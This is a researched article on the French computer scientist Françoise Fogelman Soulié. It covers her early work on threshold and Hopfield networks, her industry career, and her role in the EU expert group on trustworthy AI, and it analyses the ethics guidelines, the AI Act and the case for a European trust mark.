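# Françoise Fogelman Soulié on trustworthy AI and European AI policy

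## From neural-network research to AI policy

Françoise Fogelman Soulié is a French computer scientist who worked on the mathematics of neural networks in the 1980s, moved into the data-mining industry and later advised public bodies on artificial intelligence. Her opinions on AI policy are on record mainly because of that advisory work. In 2018 she was a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, and The Innovator interviewed her that year for its *Interview Of The Week* about Europe's position relative to the United States and China. The introduction to the interview gives a fairly full account of her career. Publishers and databases spell her name in several ways, including Fogelman-Soulié and Soulié-Fogelman.

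She studied at the École Normale Supérieure and received her doctorate in Grenoble in 1985 under François Robert. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists her thesis as *Contributions à une théorie du calcul sur réseaux* ("Contributions to a theory of computation on networks"). These networks consist of very simple units that switch on or off depending on the states of the units around them.

Networks of this kind had a poor reputation at the time. The perceptron, a machine that corrected its connection weights from examples, had raised great hopes in the 1950s, but by 1980 hardly anyone in the West still worked on such machines. Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award for his neural-network research, recalled on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that he searched the library shelves as an engineering student around 1980 and found almost nothing recent except some obscure Japanese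 papers. He blames the decline on *Perceptrons*, a late-1960s book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, which set out what a single layer of such units cannot compute. Several layers could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them. The units were binary, and a small change to a weight usually leaves a binary unit's output unchanged, so there was no slope to follow towards a better setting.

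Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, describe the same decline as one side of a long rivalry. The "symbolic" school, which programmed computers to manipulate explicit symbols by rules, dominated AI from the early 1960s and for a long time mocked and excluded neural-network researchers. In their count of scientific publications, neural networks clearly regain the lead only in the mid-1990s. LeCun's recollection slightly qualifies this account, since he told Mitchell that part of the old community continued the same work under more respectable names, such as adaptive filters and statistical pattern recognition.

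In France, the first people to return to neural networks were mostly physicists and neurobiologists. The mathematician Robert Azencott, interviewed for ENS Paris-Saclay's *The early days of artificial intelligence in France*, names the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, the physicists at the École Normale Supérieure, and Christian Jutten and Jeanny Hérault in Grenoble. He says computer scientists in image analysis held off until the early 1990s because their industrial partners wanted reliable methods and neural networks were much less predictable.

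Fogelman Soulié belonged to a smaller and poorer group, the Laboratoire de dynamique des réseaux (laboratory of network dynamics) in Paris. According to Laurent Bloch's *Un livre de Yann Le Cun* (2024), a review of LeCun's memoir on the site JFB, the group's members had posts elsewhere, more or less squatted in their rooms and shared one salvaged computer. In February 1985 she co-organised a symposium at Les Houches, in the Alps, that brought together physicists, engineers, mathematicians, neurobiologists, psychologists and a new neural-network group from Bell Labs in the United States.

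### Threshold networks and their energy

Her own work in those years dealt with threshold networks. Such a network has *n* units, each either off (0) or on (1). Unit *j* acts on unit *i* with a weight aᵢⱼ, positive or negative, and unit *i* has a threshold bᵢ. The update rule is

xᵢ(t+1) = 1 if Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) ≥ bᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

The rule can update units one at a time (sequential updating) or all at once (parallel updating). A network of *n* units has 2ⁿ possible states, so under a fixed schedule it must eventually either stop changing or repeat a cycle of states. The rule alone does not prevent that cycle from being extremely long.

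Goles Chacc, Fogelman-Soulié and Pellegrin (1985), in *Decreasing energy functions as a tool for studying threshold networks*, took up a device from physics to deal with this. One attaches to each state of the network a number, its energy, and shows that no update can raise it. For sequential updating the energy is

E(x) = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ.

Suppose that no unit acts on itself and that the weights are symmetric, aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Let unit *i* change by Δ, which is +1 if it switches on and −1 if it switches off. In the double sum xᵢ occurs twice with every other unit, once with the weight aᵢⱼ and once with aⱼᵢ. Because the two weights are equal, the two halves add up to a whole, and the change in energy is

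ΔE = −Δ (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ − bᵢ).

The sign of the bracket decides the update. A unit switches on only when the bracket is zero or positive, and off only when it is negative, so ΔE is never above zero. If the bracket is zero, the energy stays the same, but the unit can only switch on, and a network cannot keep switching units on forever. Because the network has finitely many states, it eventually reaches one that no further update changes.

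The argument fails without symmetry, as an example with two units shows. If unit 1 copies unit 2, unit 2 takes the opposite value of unit 1, and the two update in turn, they cycle forever through (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0).

Parallel updating needs a different energy, because the calculation above assumed that all the other units stood still while one changed. The remedy is to define the energy on two successive states together:

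E(t) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t−1) + Σᵢ bᵢ (xᵢ(t) + xᵢ(t−1)).

With symmetric weights, the change from one step to the next works out as

E(t+1) − E(t) = −Σᵢ (xᵢ(t+1) − xᵢ(t−1)) (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) − bᵢ).

Again no term on the right can be positive, since the second bracket determines the value of xᵢ(t+1). But this energy compares each state with the state two steps earlier, so once it stops falling, it follows only that x(t+1) = x(t−1). This is true both of a network at rest and of one that alternates between two states, but it rules out longer cycles.

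A network of two units can settle or oscillate, depending on how it is updated. Suppose each unit acts on the other with weight 1, both thresholds are 0.5, and the network starts at (1,0), with the first unit on. The sequential energy is −x₁x₂ + 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which is 0.5 at the start. If unit 1 is updated first, it receives 0 and switches off, and the network stays at (0,0), with energy 0. If unit 2 is updated first, it receives 1 and switches on, and the network stays at (1,1), also with energy 0. Sequential updating therefore always settles in this example, but the order determines the final state. In parallel updating, unit 1 receives 0 and switches off while unit 2 receives 1 and switches on, so the network alternates between (1,0) and (0,1) forever. The two-step energy remains at 0, its lowest possible value.

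The theory was applied almost at once to the threshold networks that the physicist John Hopfield had proposed as memories in 1982. The weights are chosen so that certain patterns are resting states, and a network started from a damaged copy of one of these patterns is left to run back to the original. Each stored pattern adds 1 to the weight aᵢⱼ if units *i* and *j* have the same value in it and subtracts 1 if they differ, so the weights are symmetric. Hopfield's simulations with 30 and 100 units suggested that a network can store about 0.15 patterns per unit.

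Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié (1985), in *Scaling laws for the attractors of Hopfield networks*, found that this proportion could not hold as networks grow. For each unit, they compared the contribution of the pattern in question, which is of order *n*, with the interference from the other *m* − 1 patterns, which they treated as a random walk of about *nm*/2 steps. The possible number of patterns grows in proportion to *n* if only a single unit must be stable. But a memory needs every unit in every pattern to be stable, which imposes *nm* conditions, so the number grows only as *n*/ln *n*. For 100 units, their simulations gave a limit of five to seven patterns, depending on the accepted risk of failure. They also found that better thresholds nearly double the capacity.

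Their simulations of 50 to 500 units agreed with the formula. The largest took more than four hours on a VAX, a common laboratory computer of the period. The formula assumes random, unrelated patterns. Fogelman Soulié had already tried the device on letters of the alphabet, where neighbouring points resemble each other, and Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié note that the capacity there is smaller than the formula predicts.

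In *Energy Functions in Neural Networks with Continuous Local Functions*, Fogelman Soulié, Mejia and colleagues extended the energy method from binary units to units with graded outputs, which researchers were by then using for learning tasks. Cosnard and Goles (1997), in *Discrete State Neural Networks and Energies*, later found a condition on the weights that determines exactly which sequentially updated networks have an energy function.

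### Her part in Yann LeCun's doctorate

The Innovator lists LeCun among the twenty doctoral students Fogelman Soulié advised at the University of Paris 11 in Orsay. The formal record contradicts this. LeCun took his doctorate in 1987 at Pierre-et-Marie-Curie (Paris VI), and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Maurice Milgram* lists him as Milgram's student. The same database lists twelve students under Fogelman Soulié's name, not including LeCun. The dates don't fit Orsay either. She gave Paris V as her university on her papers of 1985 and 1989, and the earliest Orsay thesis in her list is from 1990.

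LeCun's account agrees with the record. He told Mitchell that he had a fellowship and the use of his engineering school's computers, and lacked only an official adviser to "sign the papers". Milgram, who did not work on neural networks at the time, was willing to do it. LeCun found colleagues in a French group that studied what it called automata networks, and they put him in touch with the few researchers abroad who were reviving work on neural networks.

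Bloch writes that LeCun prepared his thesis in the Laboratoire de dynamique des réseaux under Fogelman Soulié's informal direction, informal because she did not yet have the qualification that French universities require of a supervisor. This is plausible, since she finished her own doctorate only in 1985, when LeCun had already begun his. Milgram was LeCun's supervisor, and Bloch places both him and Fogelman Soulié on the jury that examined the thesis, with Geoffrey Hinton, Jacques Pitrat and Bernard Angéniol. In the year of the examination, she and LeCun published a conference paper with Patrick Gallinari and Sylvie Thiria on how different network architectures perform on test tasks. The Les Houches symposium may have mattered as much as any of this, because it was where LeCun met the Bell Labs researchers who hired him three years later.

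### Spoken digits

Léon Bottou, a well-known student who does appear under her name, had written a neural-network simulator with LeCun before taking his doctorate at Orsay in 1991. In *Experiments with Time Delay Networks and Dynamic Time Warping* (1989), Bottou, Fogelman Soulié and two speech researchers tested whether a neural network could match an established method at recognising spoken words. They chose an easy and much-studied task, recognising the ten French digits spoken by people the system had not heard before.

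The established method, dynamic time warping, stretches and squeezes the time axis of a recording to match it as well as possible to a stored reference for each word, then picks the closest reference. The competing time-delay network had a first layer of eight feature detectors that scanned the recording through a short window. They used the same weights at every position, so the network could recognize a sound whether it came early or late. A second layer of eight detectors scanned the output of the first through a longer window, and ten output units, one per digit, classified the recording. Back-propagation trained the network by working backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusting the weight accordingly.

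Twenty-six speakers said each digit once. The experimenters divided the speakers alphabetically, so that their voices could not influence the split. Sixteen supplied the 160 training words and ten supplied the 100 test words. For the network, the experimenters randomly shifted each training word in time, four times, to imitate a recording cut at the wrong place.

They trained the network about thirty times, and each run took 90 minutes on a Sun workstation. The network recognised 94% of the test set in its worst run and 99% in its best, when its only mistake was to take a *neuf* (nine) for a *quatre* (four). Time warping also recognised 99 words out of 100.

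The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The 99% is the best result from some thirty attempts, and the team selected it using the same hundred words on which they measured it, although they reached that figure again a couple of times from other starting weights. With only a hundred test words, one mistake is also compatible with a true error rate of several per cent, and Bottou and colleagues call the database too small to validate the performance. However, the network used rougher data than the time-warping system, which worked from precisely cut recordings and made its one mistake because of a badly cut training reference. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a network with no special tuning could come close to a mature method and work with sloppier data. The journal version, *Speaker independent isolated digit recognition* (Bottou, Fogelman Soulié and colleagues, 1990),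 describes the task as "near real-sized".

### From Orsay to industry and policy

As a professor of computer science at Orsay, she built up a group of doctoral students. The genealogy database lists ten of them, with theses from 1990 to 1994, but it relies on submissions, so the figure of twenty in her biographies may still be right. *Françoise Fogelman Soulié*, a biography from her later years in industry, calls her Orsay group the first French research team on neural networks. That is doubtful, because Azencott founded a neural-network laboratory in 1986, and the Laboratoire de dynamique des réseaux, where she had worked, was older still.

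She then co-founded Mimetics and became its chief scientific officer. The start-up sold optical character recognition software, which used neural networks to turn images of printed or written characters into text. The product fit her earlier work, in which she had tried out Hopfield's memory on letters.

In her next jobs she moved further from neural networks toward ordinary business data. She headed a data-mining group at the IT services company Atos, then became a partner at the consultancy Business & Décision, where she set up and ran the customer relationship management unit. She then served as vice-president for innovation at KXEN, a maker of data-mining software, until SAP bought the firm.

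After the sale she joined the Institut Mines-Télécom, a French group of engineering schools, to work on TeraLab, its big data platform. She then moved to China as a professor at Tianjin University, where she headed the data science team in the School of Computer Software. By the 2018 interview she was running her own consultancy, Soulié Data Conseil.

She never quite stopped publishing. The bibliographic page *Françoise Fogelman-Soulié* lists at least 48 papers from between 1980 and 2024. They include a 2021 paper on AI and human values, whose title mentions inequality, bias and fairness, and a 2024 paper on using synthetic images to test how autonomous vehicles detect objects.

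In addition to this work, she co-founded Hub France IA, an association that promotes AI in companies and public bodies. Her profile on the OECD's AI site, *Françoise Soulie Fogelman*, links her to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental initiative. When she joined the expert group, she had spent much of her career in companies that had to sell what they built. In the interview that year, she asked for European products, "not just a law".

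## What the EU expert group meant by trustworthy AI

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, two months after publishing a European strategy for AI. Nearly 500 people applied, and the Commission chose 52. The Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018) describes them as representatives of academia, business and civil society. VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board* lists Bosch, BMW, Bayer, AXA, Google, IBM, SAP and Santander among the companies represented. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, and BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, also had seats. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that studies automated decisions, left the group in October 2018.

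The Commission wanted ethics guidelines for people who develop and use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU institutions and national governments. Neither could be binding, since expert groups cannot make law. The group had six months to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them. Smuha (2019) notes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that members criticised this timetable. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission but was not a member.

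### The Ethics Guidelines

The group presented its Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI, as they define it, has three components, which apply throughout a system's life cycle:

1. It is lawful: it complies with all the laws and regulations that apply to it.
2. It is ethical: it adheres to ethical principles and values.
3. It is robust, both technically and socially, because a system built with good intentions can still cause harm.

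The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018 had only two components, technical robustness and an "ethical purpose" that combined fundamental rights, regulation and values. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Several complained that it mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected that voluntary ethics was being offered in place of regulation. According to Smuha, a small legal task force then separated law from ethics, and the final text restated more firmly that the Guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. The final text gives detailed guidance only on ethics and robustness, and assumes compliance with the law.

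Starting from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law, the group set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. The last means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision that affects them. From these principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

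- **Human agency and oversight.** The system helps people make informed decisions, and people can oversee it.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** It resists attack, works accurately and reliably, gives reproducible results and has a fallback plan.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Its operators protect personal data, check the quality of the data they use and control access to it.
- **Transparency.** Its decisions are traceable and explained in terms suited to the listener, and people know when they are dealing with an AI system.
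- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** It avoids unfair bias, is accessible to people with disabilities and involves those it affects.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** It is sustainable and takes account of society, future generations and other living beings.
- **Accountability.** Auditors can examine its algorithms, data and design, and people it harms can obtain redress.

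These requirements can conflict, for example when a more accurate system is harder to explain. The Guidelines ask developers to weigh such conflicts openly, but treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form".

The last chapter turns each requirement into questions. For example, the principle of respect for human autonomy is that people who deal with an AI system must remain able to decide for themselves. The requirement of human agency and oversight applies this principle to the system, which a person should be able to control. That person may intervene in each decision (human-in-the-loop), monitor the system as it runs (human-on-the-loop) or decide whether and when to use it (human-in-command). The assessment list then has questions for the developer about what level of human control suits the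 use, who has that control and when they can intervene, and whether there is a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. A company selling software that sorts job applications would have to say which recruiter can overrule a rejection and at what point the recruiter sees it, rather than make a general promise to respect autonomy.

However, the list sets no pass mark, and the developer both answers the questions and judges the answers. The group had wanted to test the list on real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so it persuaded the Commission to run a pilot. Organisations tested the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews.

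### The Recommendations and the final assessment list

On the day the pilot began, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its second document, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. Its 33 recommendations cover four areas where AI should bring benefits (society, the private sector, the public sector and research) and four "enablers" that make those benefits possible.

Fogelman Soulié chose the enablers when an interviewer asked her in 2022 about the state of AI in Europe. In UnternehmerTUM's *Regulation Should Not Hurt Innovation* (2022) she credits them to the expert group and lists them as follows:

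- data and infrastructure, including open-source software libraries and schemes for sharing data;
- skills and education, including retraining the present workforce and keeping talented people;
- governance and regulation, with rules based on risk and a single European market for Trustworthy AI;
- funding and investment.

She added that the Commission had since acted on them, especially through regulation and financing. She did not mention the parts of the Recommendations about protecting people from AI, though the question was hardly about them.

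Those parts went further than the Ethics Guidelines. The group urged governments not to use AI for disproportionate mass surveillance, and wanted AI systems to identify themselves as AI when they interact with people. It also proposed that policymakers consider a compulsory Trustworthy AI assessment for systems that could significantly affect human lives, according to Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU high level working group on AI* (2019). That would have made the voluntary checklist a legal duty. The group also called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals, although Access Now asks in *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts* whether such a ban would cover insurers, creditors and social media platforms.

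The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, to July 2020, and the group finished with two more documents. One applied the Recommendations to particular sectors, including the public sector and health care. The other, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), was the checklist, revised after the pilot and released as a PDF and a prototype web tool. ALTAI keeps the seven requirements and is still a self-assessment.

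### Fogelman Soulié's part

Fogelman Soulié was certainly a member of the expert group, since GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) names her and her co-chair in that working group, the Canadian entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné, as former members. There is no record of her leading any of the expert group's working groups, and Smuha's account of the drafting does not attribute any passage to her.

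In July 2018, a few weeks after the first meeting, she told The Innovator that she would press for norms that would let a product carry a mark of trust, and for funding that went beyond research to help smaller companies. The group's Ethics Guidelines similarly include ethics by design and certification among the ways to meet the requirements, and its Recommendations ask for technical and financial support for SMEs. But European data-protection law already required privacy by design, and support for small firms is a standing theme of EU policy, so other members could easily have proposed the same things, and her contribution cannot be distinguished from theirs.

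### The ethics-washing dispute

Ethics washing means adopting voluntary ethical principles to avoid binding rules. The best-known accusation came from a member of the group, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. His task was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. In *AI at the service of society*, a presentation at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the Guidelines. The published text contains only "critical concerns".

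Metzinger made the charge publicly in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an article published as the Guidelines came out. He was not proud of the compromise, but he thought it the best text on the subject in the world. In a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy. The Guidelines partly meet this objection by applying the term to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. This makes the idea more defensible, but also harder to certify with a mark on a product.

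Ursula Pachl of BEUC, another member, supported his account of the red lines. She told AlgorithmWatch (*No red lines*) that industry members had played down the risks, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby association whose members include Google, Apple and Microsoft, declined to comment. A section on long-term risks, including the danger of extremely intelligent systems, also disappeared. Häggström (2019), a mathematician from outside the group, shared the disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. He had helped Metzinger with passages that were left out of the final version.

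Smuha gives the fullest defence. The group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Every member could publish a dissenting opinion and none did, so Metzinger signed too. The group debated long-term risks until the last hour of its last meeting. On this and the other most disputed points, opinions often did not divide between industry and the rest. Smuha answers the complaint that the Guidelines were not binding by pointing out that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines.

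The point about consensus is weaker than it seems, because a consensus rule that stops a faction from forcing a sentence into a text also helps that faction keep sentences out, and Metzinger and Pachl were complaining about deletions. However, the rules allowed a vote if consensus failed. Smuha's observation about long-term risks is more persuasive, because it suggests that lobbying was not the only reason they were deleted.

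Other members' responses were mixed. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) praised the group as "truly diverse" when the Recommendations appeared, but that praise does not address Pachl's account. Access Now, which stayed in the group, agreed that industry dominated it. Its analyst Daniel Leufer says in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that the organisation had objected to that dominance and pushed for regulation and red lines. The same article reports that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest.

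The Recommendations are the best evidence that industry had not simply captured the group. Less than three months after the Guidelines, the group, including its industry members, called for a ban on mass scoring and for new binding rules. But in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, argues that the Recommendations fail to acknowledge who holds power over data and computing infrastructure. By April 2020 Metzinger had turned to criticizing the Commission. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts when it wrote its White Paper on AI that February.

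Fogelman Soulié has no known position on the red lines. She told The Innovator that Europe had to develop its policy "independently of large American groups", which she called competitors. Google and IBM both had representatives in the expert group at the time.

### From the Guidelines to the AI Act

EPC's *AI Act Policy Brief* (2024) traces the legislation from the 2020 White Paper through the Commission's 2021 proposal to the law's passage in 2024. The Commission said in the proposal's explanatory memorandum that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the Ethics Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted.

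The final AI Act acknowledges the debt in recital 27. The recital recalls the Guidelines and names all seven requirements, but calls them "non-binding ethical principles" that should inform the design of AI and serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recitals explain a law and create no duties of their own. The duties are in the articles, and these take up the seven requirements unevenly:

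| Requirement in the Guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of the data behind high-risk systems; privacy remains mostly a matter for data-protection law |
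| Transparency | Articles 12 and 13: logs and instructions for high-risk systems; Article 50: telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data; Article 16: accessibility of high-risk systems |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 95: mostly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Articles 17 and 43: quality management and conformity assessment for high-risk systems |

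The group's requirements and the Act match closely on human oversight, for example. The 2019 assessment list included a question about whether developers had provided a stop button. Under Article 14 of the Act, the person overseeing a high-risk system must, as appropriate, be able to halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The main difference is in scope, because the group addressed its seven requirements to all AI systems, whereas most of the corresponding duties in the Act apply only to high-risk ones, such as systems used in recruitment or credit scoring.

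The Act also restored some of the firm prohibitions that Metzinger had found missing. Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. The ban applies to companies as well as governments, so it can cover an insurer or a social media platform. The Act does not cover lethal autonomous weapons, the other item on his list, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

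## Ethics built into products, and regulation that spares innovation

In 2018 Fogelman Soulié told The Innovator that Europe needs technical products with "ethics as a design principle", certified by a European mark that would give them a competitive advantage over American and Chinese products without the mark. In 2022 she told UnternehmerTUM that Europe needs regulation so that society trusts AI to be fair and beneficial, but that regulation should not hurt innovation or the economy.

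### Ethics by design

When building a tool that sorts job applications, a developer who practises ethics by design decides early which data the tool may learn from, which groups of applicants to compare in tests, and what explanation rejected applicants will get. If these questions are left to a final review, problems can be hard to fix. *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*, a 2025 guide for organisations from Hub France IA, gives the example of a CV-screening system that Amazon built in 2014. The system discriminated against women for technical jobs, and Amazon's engineers spent three years trying to correct it before the company abandoned it. The case does not prove that earlier attention would have prevented the problem.

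Good design is also not enough for a system that changes after its release. Béranger and Ait Thami argue in *Building responsible AI* that ethics by design has to be complemented by "ethics by evolution".

Fogelman Soulié has said little about methods. When UnternehmerTUM asked her in 2022 how to keep AI fair and free of bias, she pointed to European regulation and interest among companies. She said the companies' main concern was to put ethics recommendations into practice while preserving innovation. She did not propose a test for bias or a technique for explaining decisions.

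Her most recent statement is the editorial of the 2025 guide, which she signed as Hub France IA's scientific adviser, alongside Bertrand Cassar, its vice-president for trustworthy AI. They write that trustworthy AI means choosing human protection and transparency over an illusion of ease. They also present it as a way for Europe to stay independent of the world's technological powers, which is close to her 2018 argument.

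She and Cassar validated the guide, but other people wrote it, many of them from the consultancy Wavestone. Its recommendations include adding Trustworthy AI criteria to the checks a project must pass during development, and separating the people who build a system from those who evaluate it. According to the guide, trust comes from everyday use rather than from good intentions at the design stage. People must need the tool, understand it well enough to question and correct it, and have training. This fits badly with putting a mark on a product, because a certifier who examines the product before its sale cannot check any of these conditions.

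Hub France IA's ethics working group had already raised a related difficulty in *L'IA Éthique en pratique* (2024), a guide that does not list Fogelman Soulié as a contributor. The group argues that ethics cannot consist of ticking boxes, because the people involved have to discuss what each principle means in a particular use, such as which criterion of fairness between groups to apply. The guide nevertheless has pages of checklists, evidently because companies want something they can fill in. One column is for whether a point concerns the project, and another is for whether the team has dealt with it.

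### The case for a European mark

Her argument that a mark would bring a competitive advantage needs four premises:

1. Buyers value trustworthiness enough for it to affect what they buy.
2. A mark can certify it.
3. Certification costs a small firm less than it brings in.
4. Competing products do not carry the mark.

She stated only the fourth outright. The others have to be true as well, or the mark is an expense without a return.

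Some evidence supports the first premise, but it is mostly opinion. Orange's *Artificial intelligence and ethics* (2024), an interview with leaders of Positive AI, a coalition of French companies, reports that 84% of business leaders say responsible AI should be a priority. Saying so does not commit them to anything, and it does not mean they would pay more for a certified product. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. One theme was the AI Act's value as a reliable and trustworthy standard. Participants were chosen for their range of views, so the study cannot show how common this view is.

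Polytechnique Insights (2025) makes the commercial case more directly, arguing that companies that comply early gain trust and a better competitive position. Both experts it features, the founder of an AI company and a lawyer who specialises in the AI Act, have a professional interest in that conclusion.

Eline Chivot, a policy analyst, rejected the whole approach in a comment to *Fortune*, which the American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) reproduced. She called competing on ethics rather than on value and accuracy "a losing strategy". She had no more data for this forecast than Fogelman Soulié had for hers, but she was right that buyers also compare products on how well they work. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026. This gives Chivot's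 view some support, because companies that saw compliance mainly as a selling point would have had less reason to welcome a delay, although a bank may want a trustworthy system and still want more time.

Insurance could create firmer demand for certification. The legal scholar Florence G'Sell argues in Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world* (2026) that if an insurer refuses to cover a model without an independent audit, the company has to get one, whatever the law requires. The largest developers are rich enough to do without conventional insurance, but smaller firms that build applications on their models are not. Insurers' requirements would therefore give these firms a reason to seek certification even if their customers never asked for it. G'Sell's research on the question is at an early stage, and insurers disagree about whether they can cover risks such as a model's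 false statements.

### What a stamp would have to certify

The second premise is harder than it looks. Imagine a CV-screening tool that shortlists 30% of the applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B. Suppose also that someone knows which applicants are really qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Shortlisted applicants | 300 | 200 |
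| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 240 | 120 |

The tool is unfair if fairness means equal shortlisting rates, because group B's rate is two-thirds of group A's. That is also below the four-fifths minimum in a long-standing American rule of thumb. EU discrimination law sets no such fixed minimum.

The tool is fair if fairness means that equally qualified people have equal chances. In each group, it shortlists 60% of the qualified applicants (240 of 400 and 120 of 200) and 10% of the unqualified applicants (60 of 600 and 80 of 800).

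An employer might use a third criterion, the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified. That share is 80% in group A but only 60% in group B, so the tool fails again.

Better engineering would not simply remove this conflict. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants that the tool shortlists, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants that it shortlists. The proportion of the shortlist that is qualified is then

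qt / (qt + (1 − q)f).

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups and neither is zero, this proportion rises with *q*. A tool that sometimes shortlists unqualified people therefore cannot satisfy both the second and third criteria unless the two groups have the same share of qualified applicants. Someone has to make a value judgement about which criterion to satisfy.

The "qualified" label in the table may also be biased. A developer may infer it from past hiring decisions, and if recruiters undervalued group B, the figure of 200 is a product of discrimination. *De l'éthique de l'IA à la future régulation de l'IA act*, from Dares, the French labour ministry's research department, warns that an algorithm can accentuate a recruiter's bias. It lists neighbourhood, frequent job changes and gaps in a CV among the data that can lead to discrimination. Deleting the applicant's sex from the file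 is therefore not enough, because a career gap may partly reveal it.

A norm would also have to set the size of the test. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about four points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With 50 in each group, shortlisting 15 from one and 10 from the other would give the same percentages, but the margin would be about 17 points, and the tool might treat the groups identically. The results would also change with a different employer's applicants or after an update to the tool. The norm therefore has to specify the groups, the criterion, the permitted difference, the test data, the tester and the date of the next test for the stamp to mean anything.

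Existing stamps avoid much of this. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard closest to what she described in 2018, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but not that its CV tool treats two groups fairly.

Article 48 of the AI Act introduces a European mark of a kind by requiring the CE mark on high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. By using the mark, the maker declares that the product complies with EU law. Under Article 43, makers of recruitment software assess their own products, without an outside body. American and Chinese companies that sell such software in the EU need the mark too, so the fourth premise fails for recruitment software. A compulsory mark cannot set European products apart on the European market, although European firms might still gain by meeting the rules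 sooner or more cheaply.

A voluntary label could make that distinction. Hub France IA (2023) listed a "Label IA de Confiance" (trustworthy AI label) among its projects, but the 2025 guide does not include it in its summary of the Hub's work on trust. The guide also found no clear agreement on what trustworthy AI covers, which would be an obstacle for any label.

### What certification costs a small firm

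Estimates for the third premise differ widely. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in additional costs for certain high-risk systems. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, reports that when the Act was still a proposal, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system. The Commission's estimate is for one system, while the Center's is for a whole firm and consists mostly of the cost of setting up a quality-management system from nothing, which a maker of medical devices, for example, would already have.

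Suppose the maker of the CV tool earns €5,000 from each new customer after its other costs. It would need five to nine extra customers to recover the Commission's estimate of the cost, and 80 to recover the think tank's. A small software company could plausibly find five to nine, but needing 80 could put it out of business. Nobody has measured how many customers a mark brings in, so it is unclear whether the mark would recover either amount. The calculation also matters less for high-risk products, because once the duties apply, a firm that does not comply cannot legally sell them.

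### A GPAI project on regulation and innovation

Her second claim is that regulation should secure trust without hurting innovation. This is easy to agree with because it doesn't specify how much harm to innovation is too much. In 2022 she added that the AI Act would have a very significant effect on the economy and that Europe should follow its implementation carefully. Doing so requires some way of measuring the Act's economic effect.

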